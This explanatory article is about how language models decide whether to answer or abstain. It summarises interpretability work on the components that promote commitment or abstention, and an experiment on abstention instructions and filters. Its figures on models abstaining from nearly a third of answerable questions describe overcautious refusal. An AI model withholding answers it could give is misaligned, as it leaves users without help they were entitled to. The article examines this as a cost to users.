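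A language model passes a question through many layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a sublayer called an MLP, which processes the information at each word. These components add their outputs to a running total. The model uses the final total to score every token it might write first.

Nguyen and colleagues divided the possible first tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and all the rest. Their commit-abstain margin is the highest score among the rest minus the highest score among the abstaining tokens. The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining if it is negative. In 97.6% of cases, the margin matched what the models then wrote.

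In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the lower margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about which questions were unanswerable, but the margin still favoured answering about 27% of the unanswerable ones.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to every attention head and MLP sublayer and left the rest of the model unchanged:

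1. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They repeated the tuning with added pressure to turn every dial up. Components whose dials stayed down anyway were classed as promoting abstention.
3. They did the same with pressure to turn every dial down. Components whose dials stayed up were classed as promoting commitment, meaning a definite answer.

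In a typical model, about 5% of the components promoted either commitment to an answer or abstention. Those that promote commitment tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. By the time the abstention components act, the running total often favours an answer too strongly for them to reverse it.

Moderately amplifying the outputs of the abstention components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when these outputs were multiplied by 1,000.

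However, early and late components do more than push in opposite directions. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that supposedly promote commitment, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. They interpret this to mean that these components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them destroys useful information.

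The study also doesn't explain how the models came to work this way. The cause might be years of tests that reward guessing, or ordinary pretraining on text in which people mostly give answers. The study also doesn't cover questions that have an answer but that the model gets wrong, such as an obscure birthday, which are the questions the lower bound for base models concerns.

### Reading the signal directly

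If the components carry information that the final margin loses, another program might be able to use it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide from these components' contributions whether the model should answer. Its decision was correct on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than with the margin. A network given the same number of other components, chosen at random, did hardly better than the margin, which suggests that the selected components contain useful information.

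Most of the network's improvement came from reducing needless abstentions. The share of answerable questions on which the system abstained fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, as the reported averages suggest, the system still tried to answer about a quarter of those, down from about 30%.

It also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions not used in training. This is encouraging after the selector in the previous section failed to transfer to new questions, though the two studies measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues count a decision to answer as correct if the question is answerable, even if the answer is false, so their 81.4% can't be compared with accuracy when answering.

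Within each model family that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model was generally better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. OpenAI, by contrast, has claimed that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. Its example is a question in Māori, to which a model that can't read Māori can simply reply "I don't know", while a model that can read a little must estimate its confidence. The claim is plausible for a language the model can't read at all.

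### An instruction and a filter

Developers who can't inspect a model's components can still ask it to abstain or block some of its answers. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested both methods on three older OpenAI models. The instruction told the model to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The filter blocked an answer if the average of three measures was too low:

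- how many of three sampled responses agreed with each other
- how similar the response was when the question was reworded
- how many of the words in the response appeared in the supplied text

The right response to 40 of the 50 questions was to abstain, because the supplied text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory. Hintsanen counts any answer to those 40 as a hallucination.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
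|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction only | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Filter only | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The combination reduced hallucination from 30–50% to 0–4%, but nearly all of the reduction came from the instruction. Adding the filter made no difference for two of the models and prevented one hallucination in 50 questions for the third.

The filter's main weakness was contradictory evidence. When two sources gave different dates, for example, the models often picked one and repeated it consistently. That date also appeared in the text, so the answer scored well on all three measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered 70% of these questions despite the filter.

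With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-cautious abstention, but one case in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. Overall accuracy was 96–98%, but a program that always abstained would have been correct on 40 of the 50 questions (80%) with no hallucinations.

Hintsanen ran a larger test with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and supplied no text with any of them. Without the instruction or the filter, all three models answered every question, and the test counted every answer as a hallucination. But a model may well know the correct answer without a text, and a true answer is not a hallucination in the sense used here. The test therefore measures only whether each method can make a model abstain. The filter did so on at least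 98% of the questions, partly because an answer without a supplied text automatically gets zero on the third measure. With the instruction alone, the two newer models abstained on every question and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62%.

This experiment and the one by Nguyen and colleagues mainly use questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Instructions can be very effective on such questions. The SimpleQA results are less favourable because those questions have answers, and the model has to estimate how reliable its memory is.

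### What users lose

These experiments counted right and wrong answers, and none measured whether people would rather have an abstention or a guess. How much harm an error does depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. Overstating the lift's limit is also much worse than understating it.

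Users rarely state a threshold, so a developer has to choose a default. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify how large the differences are, and nobody can calculate the best rate of abstention without knowing that.

A company might fear that people would abandon a chatbot that abstained as often as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. This is a conjecture about customer behavior, which error rates don't measure. People may prefer a confident answer, especially if they never find out that it was false. If so, choosing models by immediate user satisfaction could reward guessing, as accuracy benchmarks do.

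The loss may be smaller than the 63% abstention rate suggests. Models rarely make mistakes about widely repeated facts, such as the capitals of countries, so a well-calibrated model would have no reason to abstain on them. How often users saw an abstention would depend on how obscure their questions were. Most of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld would also have been worthless to anyone who couldn't check them, because a user who switched to a chatbot that always guessed would get wrong answers to about nine in ten of those questions.

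A guess can still be useful to someone who can check it. If a right answer saves an hour's work and testing a guess takes one minute, a guess with a 9% chance of being right is worth testing. A programmer who can run a suggested fix is sometimes in this position, but a patient asking about a dose usually isn't. An assistant could offer the programmer a clearly labelled guess and abstain for the patient. But Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore warnings about low confidence, and for them it may be better to withhold the answer.

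Users have more reason to complain when a model abstains on a question it could have answered. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the models leaned towards abstaining on nearly a third of the answerable questions. An added network reduced this to about an eighth. Such improvements make a model more useful without adding false answers.
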